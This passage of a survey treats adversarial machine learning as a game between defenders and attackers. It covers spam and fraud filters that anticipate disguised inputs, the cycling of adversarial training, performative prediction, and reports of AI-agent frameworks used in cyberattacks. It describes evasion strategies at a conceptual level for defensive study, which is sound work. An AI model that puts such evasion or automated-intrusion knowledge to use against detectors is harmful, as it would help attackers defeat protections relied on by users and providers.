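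- attacker: P(no alarm | q) − c(q)
- defender: −P(no alarm | q) − γ · P(alarm | p)

The number γ reflects how common attackers are and how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed attack.

This game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that it has one in mixed strategies under mild conditions. The main condition is that only one distribution, q*, minimizes the attacker's cost function. At equilibrium, the defender can use a likelihood ratio test, which raises an alarm if the observed sequence is more than γ times as probable under the attacker's strategy as under p.

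The main result is that, for large n, the defender's error shrinks exponentially with the number of observations n, at the same rate as if every attacker used q*. With enough observations, the defender will almost certainly detect any distribution in Q, so attackers gain little by putting more effort into disguise.

In one numerical example, each observation is 0 or 1. Normal users produce a 1 with probability 0.5. The attacker chooses its own probability of producing a 1 and incurs a penalty equal to that probability's distance from 0.8. The error after n observations falls roughly as e^(−0.054n), so it halves about every 13 observations.

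The result also requires every distribution in Q to resemble q* more than it resembles normal behaviour. In a second example, the attacker can choose any frequency from 0.6 to 0.9. It loses least at 0.9, and moving away from 0.9 adds a loss of three times the distance. A frequency of 0.6 looks more like normal behaviour than like q*. Choosing it loses the attacker 0.9, less than the 1 it gains by escaping. The error now halves about every 22 observations, whereas a defender who assumed that all attackers used q* would expect it to halve about every 6.

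Yasodharan and Loiseau's game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although they say it lacks the helpful properties of one. The term c(q) depends only on the attacker's choice and the false-alarm term only on the defender's, so both cancel in the way Heyman's lemma describes. They use the equivalent game to compute their examples, after limiting the attacker to 100 distributions. The full game is hard because the number of choices is infinite, not because of the payoffs.

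The model suits an attacker who sets up a process, such as a template that generates spam, and leaves it running. A spammer who writes each message individually has more control than the model allows. A spammer who opens a new account after every few messages keeps n small.

### Unknown costs in a Bayesian game

In Yasodharan and Loiseau's model, the defender knows the attacker's costs, but Brückner and colleagues found no good way to estimate them. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) represent the defender's beliefs about these costs as a probability distribution, called a prior. They study regression, the prediction of a number, and give conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium.

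*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) restates and extends this model. The attacker knows how much weight it gives each prediction relative to the penalty for altering the data, while the defender knows only the prior over those weights. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the defender's model minimizes its average loss over the prior, and every possible attacker best-responds to that model. If the prior puts all its probability on one attacker, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

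The earlier insurance example shows why a single best guess about how customers behave is not enough. A customer whose honest premium is $1,000 and who wants to pay $600 pays (1000 + 600α)/(1 + α), where α is larger for customers who misreport more readily. Suppose α is 0 for half the customers and 1 for the other half. The first half pay $1,000 and the second half pay $800, for an average of $900. An insurer that assumed every customer had the average α of 1/2 would expect $867 per customer.

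Guo and colleagues extend the conditions for a unique equilibrium, which they say previously covered only quadratic costs, to other smooth convex costs, including the logistic loss. Their condition is similar to Rosen's test but averaged over the prior. The computation grows with the number of possible attackers because each needs its own altered copy of the data. With 400 emails, 1,000 words and 10 possible attackers, there are about 4 million unknowns. One of their algorithms limits the work per step by updating only one randomly drawn attacker.

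For attackers with quadratic costs, Guo and colleagues suggest substituting the attacker's best reply into the defender's cost and minimizing the result. This solves the Stackelberg version of the game instead of the simultaneous version they define.

The same approach works for classification. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau model a defender who assigns a probability to each of several types of attacker. They show that the defender can work out the chance of flagging each input from only one number per type, G, which is the most that this type can expect to gain at equilibrium.

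Their card-fraud example has one type of thief, who gains the amount A of an undetected payment and nothing if caught. The bank flags a payment with probability 1 − G/A, or never if A is below G. Larger payments are caught more often, so every amount above G yields the thief G on average. When blocking an honest payment costs the bank 0.6% of the payment, the bank flags €700 payments about 90% of the time, so G is about €70. When the cost is 7.4%, it flags them only about 10% of the time, and G is about €630. The honest payments come from a real dataset of 284,807 transactions, but the thieves are simulated, so the example illustrates the equilibrium without testing whether real fraudsters follow it.

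### Simulating the attacker's decision

In these Bayesian games, the attacker has to predict the defender's choice, which requires knowing the defender's costs and prior. Adversarial risk analysis drops this requirement. The defender treats the attacker's decision as an uncertain event, estimates its probability, and solves an ordinary decision problem. Naveiro and colleagues apply the method to spam and trace its Bayesian view of games to 1982 work by Kadane and Larkey and by Raiffa.

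Let π(x → x′) be the defender's probability that an attacker who starts with the spam message x will send x′. Dalvi and colleagues' formula for how often x′ appears in spam then becomes

P(x′ | spam) = Σ π(x → x′) P(x | spam),

with the sum again over all possible originals. In their version, every π is 0 or 1, because the defender knows exactly what the attacker will do. Here the defender estimates π by simulation:

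1. Draw one possible attacker at random. This means drawing a gain from delivery, a loss from being caught, a cost per change, and the attacker's estimate of the chance that the filter will block each disguise.
2. Find the disguise of x with the highest expected utility for that attacker.
3. Repeat this many times, and set π(x → x′) to the fraction of simulated attackers who chose x′.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine P(x′ | spam) with the overall share of spam and the frequency of x′ in honest mail. This gives the probability that the message is spam.
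5. Block or deliver the message, whichever has the higher expected utility for the defender.

In an invented example, a provider handles 1,000 emails, of which 300 are spam. A certain wording appears in 20% of the honest mail, or 140 messages, and in 5% of unaltered spam, or 15 messages. Spammers could convert another 150 spam messages to this wording. The provider believes that disguising a message costs a spammer 6 and that the gain from delivery is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If spammers expect this wording to get through and unaltered spam to be blocked, they disguise a message whenever the gain exceeds 6. The provider therefore expects them to convert 40% of the 150 messages, or 60.

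| Provider's assumption | Spam with this wording | All mail with this wording | Chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 15 | 155 | 0.10 |
| 40% disguise | 75 | 215 | 0.35 |
| All disguise | 165 | 305 | 0.54 |

A provider that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad blocks a message if its chance of being spam is above 0.5. Based on its own beliefs, it would therefore deliver a message with this wording, but it would block the message if it assumed that every spammer who could use the disguise did.

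The 40% can describe either a population of spammers with different gains or the provider's uncertainty about a single spammer. The chance that one message is spam is 0.35 in both cases. But if one spammer sends all the spam and has the same gain from every message, the provider will see either 15 or 165 spam messages with this wording, never the average of 75. Its mistakes will then occur together instead of averaging out.

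### Results on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, described by 54 words. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message. It gained 5 for a delivered message, lost 5 for a blocked one and lost 0.5 for adding a word. Its utility grew exponentially with its winnings, which made it risk-seeking. With these numbers, adding a word would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of delivery from 50% to 65%, but not if it raised it only to 60%.

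The defender's distributions had the spammer's true values as their means. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data, with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake. The "sampled" versions save time by considering only some of the messages from which each email might have come.

| Filter, under attack | Accuracy | Honest mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
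| Adversarial risk analysis | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| Half of originals sampled | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| A tenth of originals sampled | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% |

(The paper prints 0.680 for the honest mail that naive Bayes blocked, but only 0.068 fits the reported accuracy.)

The new filter did better under attack than naive Bayes did without an attack, mainly because it blocked less legitimate mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that their simulated spammer almost always adds a word, so an unaltered message that looks like spam probably comes from an honest sender. This advantage would disappear if many spammers did not disguise their messages. Dalvi and colleagues' adapted filter had the same weakness, although giving undisguised spam a small probability is safer than giving it none.

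When the spammer could add two words, the version that sampled half of the originals still beat naive Bayes on three collections.

| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, new filter | Honest mail blocked by new filter | Spam missed by new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

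Naive Bayes missed all of the spam in the Enron and Ling-Spam collections. The new filter was a large improvement, but it blocked 13% of legitimate mail on Enron, a rate few providers could accept.

### The cost of simulation

The filter has to consider every message that could have become the one it received. If a spammer can add at most one word, an email containing 10 of the listed words has 11 possible originals, including the email unchanged. If the spammer can add up to two, it has 56, and with no limit it has 1,024. Naveiro and colleagues run 1,000 simulations for each original, and each simulated spammer has to compare dozens of possible additions. All of this has to run after the email arrives and before the filter can classify it.

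Sampling half of the originals typically halved the running time. The average speed-up was larger, about 5.3 times, because the program stops early once the evidence for spam is strong enough. In a separate test, spreading the work over a 16-core processor made the program almost 5 times faster.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues adapt the method to more kinds of classifier. The original version needs a model of how often each input occurs in each class, which naive Bayes provides but many other classifiers do not. The new version draws examples resembling the training data, simulates an attack on each malicious one, and keeps those that end up close to the received input. It then averages the ordinary classifier's predictions for the unaltered versions of these examples.

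They tested it on four classes of program: trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. Each program had 76 yes-or-no features, of which the attacker could change one. The attack lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 68% to 52%, and the new method raised it to 66%. A simpler defence, which assumed every program one change away was equally likely to be the original, left it at 52%. The improvement in this test therefore came from predicting which alterations the attacker would prefer, not just from allowing for alterations. But the defender's beliefs were again centred on the attacker's true values.

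Even this version is too slow for images, which have far more features, so for neural networks Gallego and colleagues move the simulation to training. They attack training images with a random strength, a random number of steps and some added noise, to reflect uncertainty about the attacker. They then train the network to give the original and altered images similar scores. The trained network classifies images without any simulation.

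On handwritten digits, this network resisted two standard attacks better than a network given ordinary adversarial training. Gallego and colleagues attribute this to the modelled uncertainty, but their training procedure also rewards similar scores directly, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Researchers continue to use the approach outside classification. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies it to planning a convoy's route through a city during an insurgency, with a prior over the type of opponent the convoy faces. In its simulations, the traveller benefits from using adversarial risk analysis.

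### When the prior is wrong

A prior can be badly wrong without changing the decision. In the worked example, a provider that considers both mistakes equally bad delivers messages with the wording unless it expects spammers to disguise more than five sixths of the convertible spam. It would expect that only if the spammers' largest possible gain were above 36 instead of 10.

Another provider might consider missed spam twice as bad as a blocked honest message, and so block any message with more than a one-in-three chance of being spam. If spammers' gains range up to 10, a message with this wording has a 0.35 chance of being spam, and the provider blocks it. If gains range only up to 9, spammers disguise just a third of the convertible spam, the chance falls to 0.32, and the provider delivers the message. To choose correctly, this provider would need to know the spammers' profits to within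 about 10%, which is unlikely.

To test their filter against wrong assumptions about the spammer, Naveiro and colleagues varied the simulated spammer's estimates of the chance of being blocked. They compared their filter, which allows for uncertainty about those estimates, with a game-theoretic one that treats them as known. The two did about equally well when the spammer behaved almost as assumed. When the spammer's estimates were further from those assumed, their filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. It did worse when it allowed for more uncertainty than there really was.

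These tests did not vary the spammer's goals. The defender's prior for the gain from a delivered message had a mean of 5, which was the true value, and a standard deviation of only 0.1. A real provider's guess about a spammer's profit could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### What the attacker expects the defender to do

To simulate the attacker, the defender has to estimate how likely the attacker thinks each disguise is to be blocked. The attacker's own estimate depends on what the attacker believes about the defender, including the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and this regress has no natural end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution there.

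In their experiments, they stop after one step. They assume that the spammer's estimate is close to the probability that a message is spam, calculated as if every spam message that could take that form did. In the worked example, this estimate is 0.54. A spammer who expected to be blocked 54% of the time would need a gain of at least 13 to make disguise worthwhile, so no spammer would disguise a message. The provider's estimate of the probability that the message is spam would then fall from 0.35 to 0.10.

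The rule also treats the chance that a message is spam as the chance that the filter will block it, though the two can be very different. A filter that blocks only messages with a spam probability above 0.5 will always deliver a message with a probability of 0.35.

Level-k thinking limits the regress of players reasoning about each other's reasoning by giving each player a fixed depth of reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) applies this idea to programs that learn from repeated decisions while facing an opponent.

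For the provider that considers missed spam twice as bad, the answer depends on where the reasoning stops:

- If the provider ignores disguise, it delivers the wording.
- Spammers who expect this disguise 40% of the convertible spam, so a provider that predicts their response blocks the wording.
- Spammers who expect the wording to be blocked do not disguise anything, so a provider that predicts this delivers it again.

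The provider needs some evidence of how far ahead spammers think, and the payoffs alone do not provide it.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* mentions another option, mirror equilibrium, for opponents who also have to learn about the payoffs. The defender assumes that the attacker is doing the same kind of analysis, and looks for mutually consistent beliefs for the two sides. This stops the regress without requiring the defender to choose a depth, but it brings back some of the consistency requirements that adversarial risk analysis was meant to avoid.

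### Beliefs that are not an equilibrium

A game theorist can object that acting on the defender's beliefs may make them false. The second provider blocks the wording because it expects 40% of the convertible spam to be disguised. If spammers discover or anticipate the block, they will stop disguising their spam. The provider's prediction will then be wrong, and 90% of the messages it blocks for using that wording will be honest.

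The game has a mixed equilibrium in which the provider blocks the wording one time in 19. Disguising a message is then worthwhile only if the gain is above 6.33, so spammers disguise 55 of the 150 messages. The wording appears in 70 spam messages and 140 honest ones, so a message containing it has a one-in-three chance of being spam. At that probability, this provider is indifferent between blocking the message and letting it through.

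Naveiro and colleagues reply with their objection to the assumption of common knowledge. To play this equilibrium, the spammers would have to know how bad the provider considers each mistake, how much mail of each kind it receives and what it believes about the spammers' gains. A defender who does not expect the attacker to play the equilibrium has no reason to play it either, but still has to decide what to do with the message.

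The numbers partly support this reply. If the provider loses 1 point for each honest message it blocks and 2 for each spam message it misses, always blocking the wording loses it 140 points per 1,000 emails, whatever the spammers do. It loses the same amount at the equilibrium, so in this case it is no worse off ignoring the equilibrium, even if the spammers learn its policy.

The provider has no such protection if its beliefs lead it to deliver messages with the wording. Suppose it believes that gains go up to 9 when they actually go up to 20. Spammers then disguise 70% of the convertible messages, and the provider loses 240 points by missing 120 spam messages. A defender using adversarial risk analysis can limit this risk by calculating each option's worst outcome as well as its expected utility.

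The defender also gives up the benefits of being unpredictable. Adversarial risk analysis selects the option with the highest expected utility, so, apart from ties and simulation noise, it gives the same message the same label every time. A spammer with a test account can discover that label, whatever the defender believed when calculating it.

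## Repeated adaptation and the behaviour of real attackers

A spammer who finds out how a filter labels a message will change the message. The provider will then retrain the filter, and the spammer will test it again. Dalvi and colleagues mostly studied a single round of this contest. They also simulated many rounds to see whether the two sides would settle at an equilibrium, but the sides never reached one.

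### The same words every other round

In each round, the simulated spammer trains a naive Bayes model to imitate the provider's latest filter and finds the smallest change that disguises its spam from that model. The provider responds with an adapted filter like the one described earlier, and that filter's labels become the training data for the next imitation. The imitations performed about as well as the real filters, so the spammer was not attacking a much weaker target. The test used the Ling-Spam collection, and the spammer could only add words.

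The adapted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, especially when blocking an honest message lost the provider 1,000 points. But its average payoff kept alternating between two values.

To see why, suppose "phonology" appears in 10% of honest mail and "syntax" in 8%, and each appears in 1% of undisguised spam. The spammer adds one word to every message, choosing the word with the lowest log-odds of spam.

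| Mail used for training | Log-odds of "phonology" | Log-odds of "syntax" | Word the spammer adds next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disguise | −2.3 | −2.1 | phonology |
| Round 1 | 2.3 | −2.1 | syntax |
| Round 2 | −2.3 | 2.5 | phonology |
| Round 3 | 2.3 | −2.1 | syntax |

In round 1, the spammer adds "phonology". The word then appears in all the spam, so the retrained model treats it as a sign of spam. In round 2, the spammer adds "syntax" instead. Because the spammer starts from the original messages each round, "phonology" again appears in 1% of spam, and the model stops treating it as a sign of spam when it is retrained. In round 3, the spammer adds "phonology" again.

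The cycle depends partly on forgetting earlier rounds. If the model were trained on rounds 1 and 2 together, each word would appear in about half the spam and get positive log-odds (1.6 and 1.8), so the spammer would need a third word. But using more rounds does not always stop the cycling. When Torkamani and Lowd averaged their learner's weights over many rounds, the results still oscillated.

### Alternating training

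Adversarial training simulates a similar contest by alternating between attacking the current model and refitting it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this alternation can go on forever even though the game has a robust equilibrium.

Their game is zero-sum and has a linear classifier, two classes labelled +1 and −1, and an attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε. A typical feature averages μ in the +1 class and −μ in the other. If μ is smaller than ε, the attacker can push the two averages past each other, and Balcan and colleagues call the feature non-robust. In one of their tests, μ was 0.01 and ε was 0.02:

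1. The model gives the feature a positive weight, because it is higher in the +1 class.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in the +1 class and raises it by 0.02 in the other. The +1 class now averages −0.01.
3. The refitted model gives the feature a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses the shift, the +1 class averages 0.03, and the next model's weight is positive again.

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes the feature's average zero in both classes. The defender's best response is then to give the feature no weight, so the attacker cannot gain by shifting it differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features.

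The defender can reach that kind of classifier by anticipating the attack instead of reacting to the last one. For a linear model, a formula gives the worst attack on any set of weights. Balcan and colleagues put this formula into the defender's objective and minimize the result directly. Their test data had one feature that gave the right class 70% of the time and 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a model with 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. The direct method produced a model with 70% accuracy in both cases.

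A second test, on handwritten zeros and ones, varied the number of small steps that alternating training took in each round towards the best reply to the current attack. With one step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by 10 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 20. Adapting more to the latest attack therefore made the defender less robust in this test.

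The equilibrium also depends on what the attacker wants. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker alters data even when this does not change the prediction. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker is penalized slightly for altering images, and the game has no pure equilibrium. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that such equilibrium results rest on toy models, such as linear classifiers, and do not explain how practical networks train. It attributes robust overfitting to networks memorizing non-robust features late in training, when the step size drops, whereas Robey and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's objective.

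### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give conditions under which retraining does settle. They study any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data after the deployment of a model with parameters θ. They define two kinds of solution:

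- θ is stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ).
- θ is optimal if its average loss on D(θ) is at most that of any other model θ′ on D(θ′).

Retraining a stable model on the data it produces returns the same model. If the data come from attackers who best-respond to the classifier, a stable model is the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium, because each side responds optimally to the other. Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimal model is the Stackelberg solution.

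One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the stable and optimal forecasts differ. A coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody forecast it, but a forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads by a quarter of the excess. A forecast of 76.7% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable forecast. A forecaster who started at 90% and retrained on the results would lower the forecast to 80%, then 77.5%, and eventually settle at the stable forecast.

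Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss bends upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold if this factor is 0.5, but may leave 35% of it if the factor is 0.9. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

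Retraining can also fail when a small change in the model makes the data jump. Suppose a model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is 0 if the number is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a squared error of 1 every time, while always outputting 1/2 would have an error of 1/4. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer causes similar jumps, since a small change in the classifier's weights can move all the spam from one word to another.

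If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other, so the difference matters little when attackers barely react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also describes the stable point as a good approximation under certain assumptions. When attackers react strongly, a defender who keeps the stable model may incur an avoidable loss in every later round. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) instead treats each deployment as an experiment that reveals how the data change in response. A spam filter provider using this approach would have to test filters that might perform badly on customers' mail.

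Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails if an attacker learns a new technique between the two deployments.

A contest can also stop because neither side gains from further changes. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) applies this argument to a detector that flags a computer as infected if it sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The spammer would lose sales by sending less, and a lower limit would flag too many honest users. However, the argument does not account for the defender's incentive to raise the limit. If every infected computer stays under the limit, flagging the computers above it produces only false alarms, so the defender gains by raising it, and the spammer can then send more. The paper's formal model avoids this problem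 because the attacker commits to a strategy first. The paper uses the predicted end state to choose features, since a feature that works well at first may be of little use once attackers have adapted.

### What real attackers do

To test these models properly, a provider would have to change its classifier and record how attackers changed their inputs in response. None of the evasion studies discussed so far did this, not even those that tested filters on later mail.

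The most recent evidence concerns network break-ins more than disguised inputs, but it shows how fast attackers work, how much they probe and which targets they prefer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct AI agents through a break-in. Security teams originally built these programs to test their own defences.

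PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarizes reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC. The reports describe agents that scan exposed systems, try credentials and adapt when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. A provider that retrains once a week would face many such adaptations between updates.

**Probing.** The NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from each failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 host computers running them. These reports support models in which the attacker learns about the defence by testing it, such as Lowd and Meek's. However, the NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Quieter attackers are less likely to appear in such reports, so the evidence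 probably overstates how much attackers probe.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the frameworks mostly attack easy targets such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual review began with one of four familiar methods: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services. Cost-minimizing attackers would behave this way, but so would attackers who run a popular tool with its default settings.

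Evidence that attackers switch methods when costs change would better distinguish the two explanations. According to figures from Verizon's data breach report, cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the share of breaches that began with a software vulnerability rose from 20% to 31% in a year and overtook the share that began with stolen credentials. Attackers' methods do change, but these figures do not show what each method cost them.

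Attackers' abilities may also differ from what a defender expects. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that how well attackers coordinate their tools ("orchestration") now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. A defender whose prior is that only a few experts can carry out sophisticated attacks may therefore underestimate everyone else. This sample, too, includes only the people Anthropic caught.

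### Attackers who make mistakes

Dalvi and colleagues expected real adversaries to act suboptimally much of the time and wanted later models to allow for it. A common way to do so is quantal response, in which the attacker chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the action's expected payoff. If λ is 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any action. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to choose the best action. For any positive λ, the more expected payoff a mistake loses, the less likely the attacker is to make it.

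Such mistakes matter most when the defender relies on deterrence. In the earlier game where an attacker either strikes or stays away, the provider can deter a perfectly rational attacker by running the strict filter just over half the time, which makes the expected payoff of an attack slightly negative. But a quantal attacker barely responds to such a small difference and still attacks about half the time, leaving the provider with a payoff of about 1.5 instead of almost 2.5. The table shows what the provider should do instead.

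| Attacker | Best share of time for the strict filter | Provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 100% | 1.73 |
| λ = 5 | about 77% | 2.14 |
| Perfectly rational | just over 50% | almost 2.5 |

In other games, the attacker's mistakes don't change the defender's best choice. When the spammer earns more from plain spam under either filter, as in the example about the cost of pessimism, the provider should run the strict filter unless it expects more than two thirds of the spam to be disguised. A quantal spammer never disguises more than half, so the strict filter is still the better choice.

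None of the spam, fraud or malware studies discussed above estimated λ from real attackers, so how well quantal response fits real attackers is unknown. Estimating λ would be difficult even with good data, because an attacker with λ = 5 and a stake of $1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and a stake of $5. A defender who does not know the stakes therefore cannot tell how careful the attacker is.

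Attackers' behaviour may vary even when none of them makes mistakes. In Naveiro and colleagues' simulations, every attacker chooses optimally, but attackers differ in their costs and beliefs, so the defender still sees a mixture of actions. Following individual attackers over time would help to distinguish such differences from mistakes, because a careless attacker's choices vary from one occasion to the next, while an attacker with unusual costs keeps making the same unusual choice.

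### When adapting becomes cheap

In 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027 and so increase the volume of attacks. Its November 2026 account fits this forecast. Martin reports that the agency found the new frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

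Attacks that take less effort still change the game, even if the methods are old. Automation, like the synonyms discussed earlier, makes disguise worthwhile for spammers who would otherwise have left their messages unchanged. It also makes long series of test queries worthwhile against smaller targets.

Retraining may also stop converging. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants change their data by an amount inversely proportional to the cost of changing it. Halving that cost doubles the sensitivity ε. If εβ/γ was 0.6, it rises to 1.2, and retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge. The Stackelberg model also becomes more realistic when attackers adapt within minutes and the defender within days.

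Automation saves labour, but a heavily disguised attack is still less effective. Equilibria that depend on this loss can survive cheaper tools.

The defender can also make adaptation harder again without changing the classifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make, slowing the creation of new accounts, giving outsiders uninformative error messages, and planting decoys that use up an agent's time and attempts. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggested something similar for online lending, where checking whether applicants own their homes makes it harder to lie about it.

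The finding that attacks are not novel may not last. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the NCSC still expects AI to be used more for scaling up existing techniques than for finding new vulnerabilities. But it also describes urgent repairs after AI helped discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. On December 1, a week after describing familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A defender who has listed the attacker's possible actions can plan for faster and cheaper versions of them, but not for an action missing from the list.

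Attackers may also become harder to detect. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could put more emphasis on stealth, and defenders who block today's easily detected frameworks give developers a reason to make stealthier ones.
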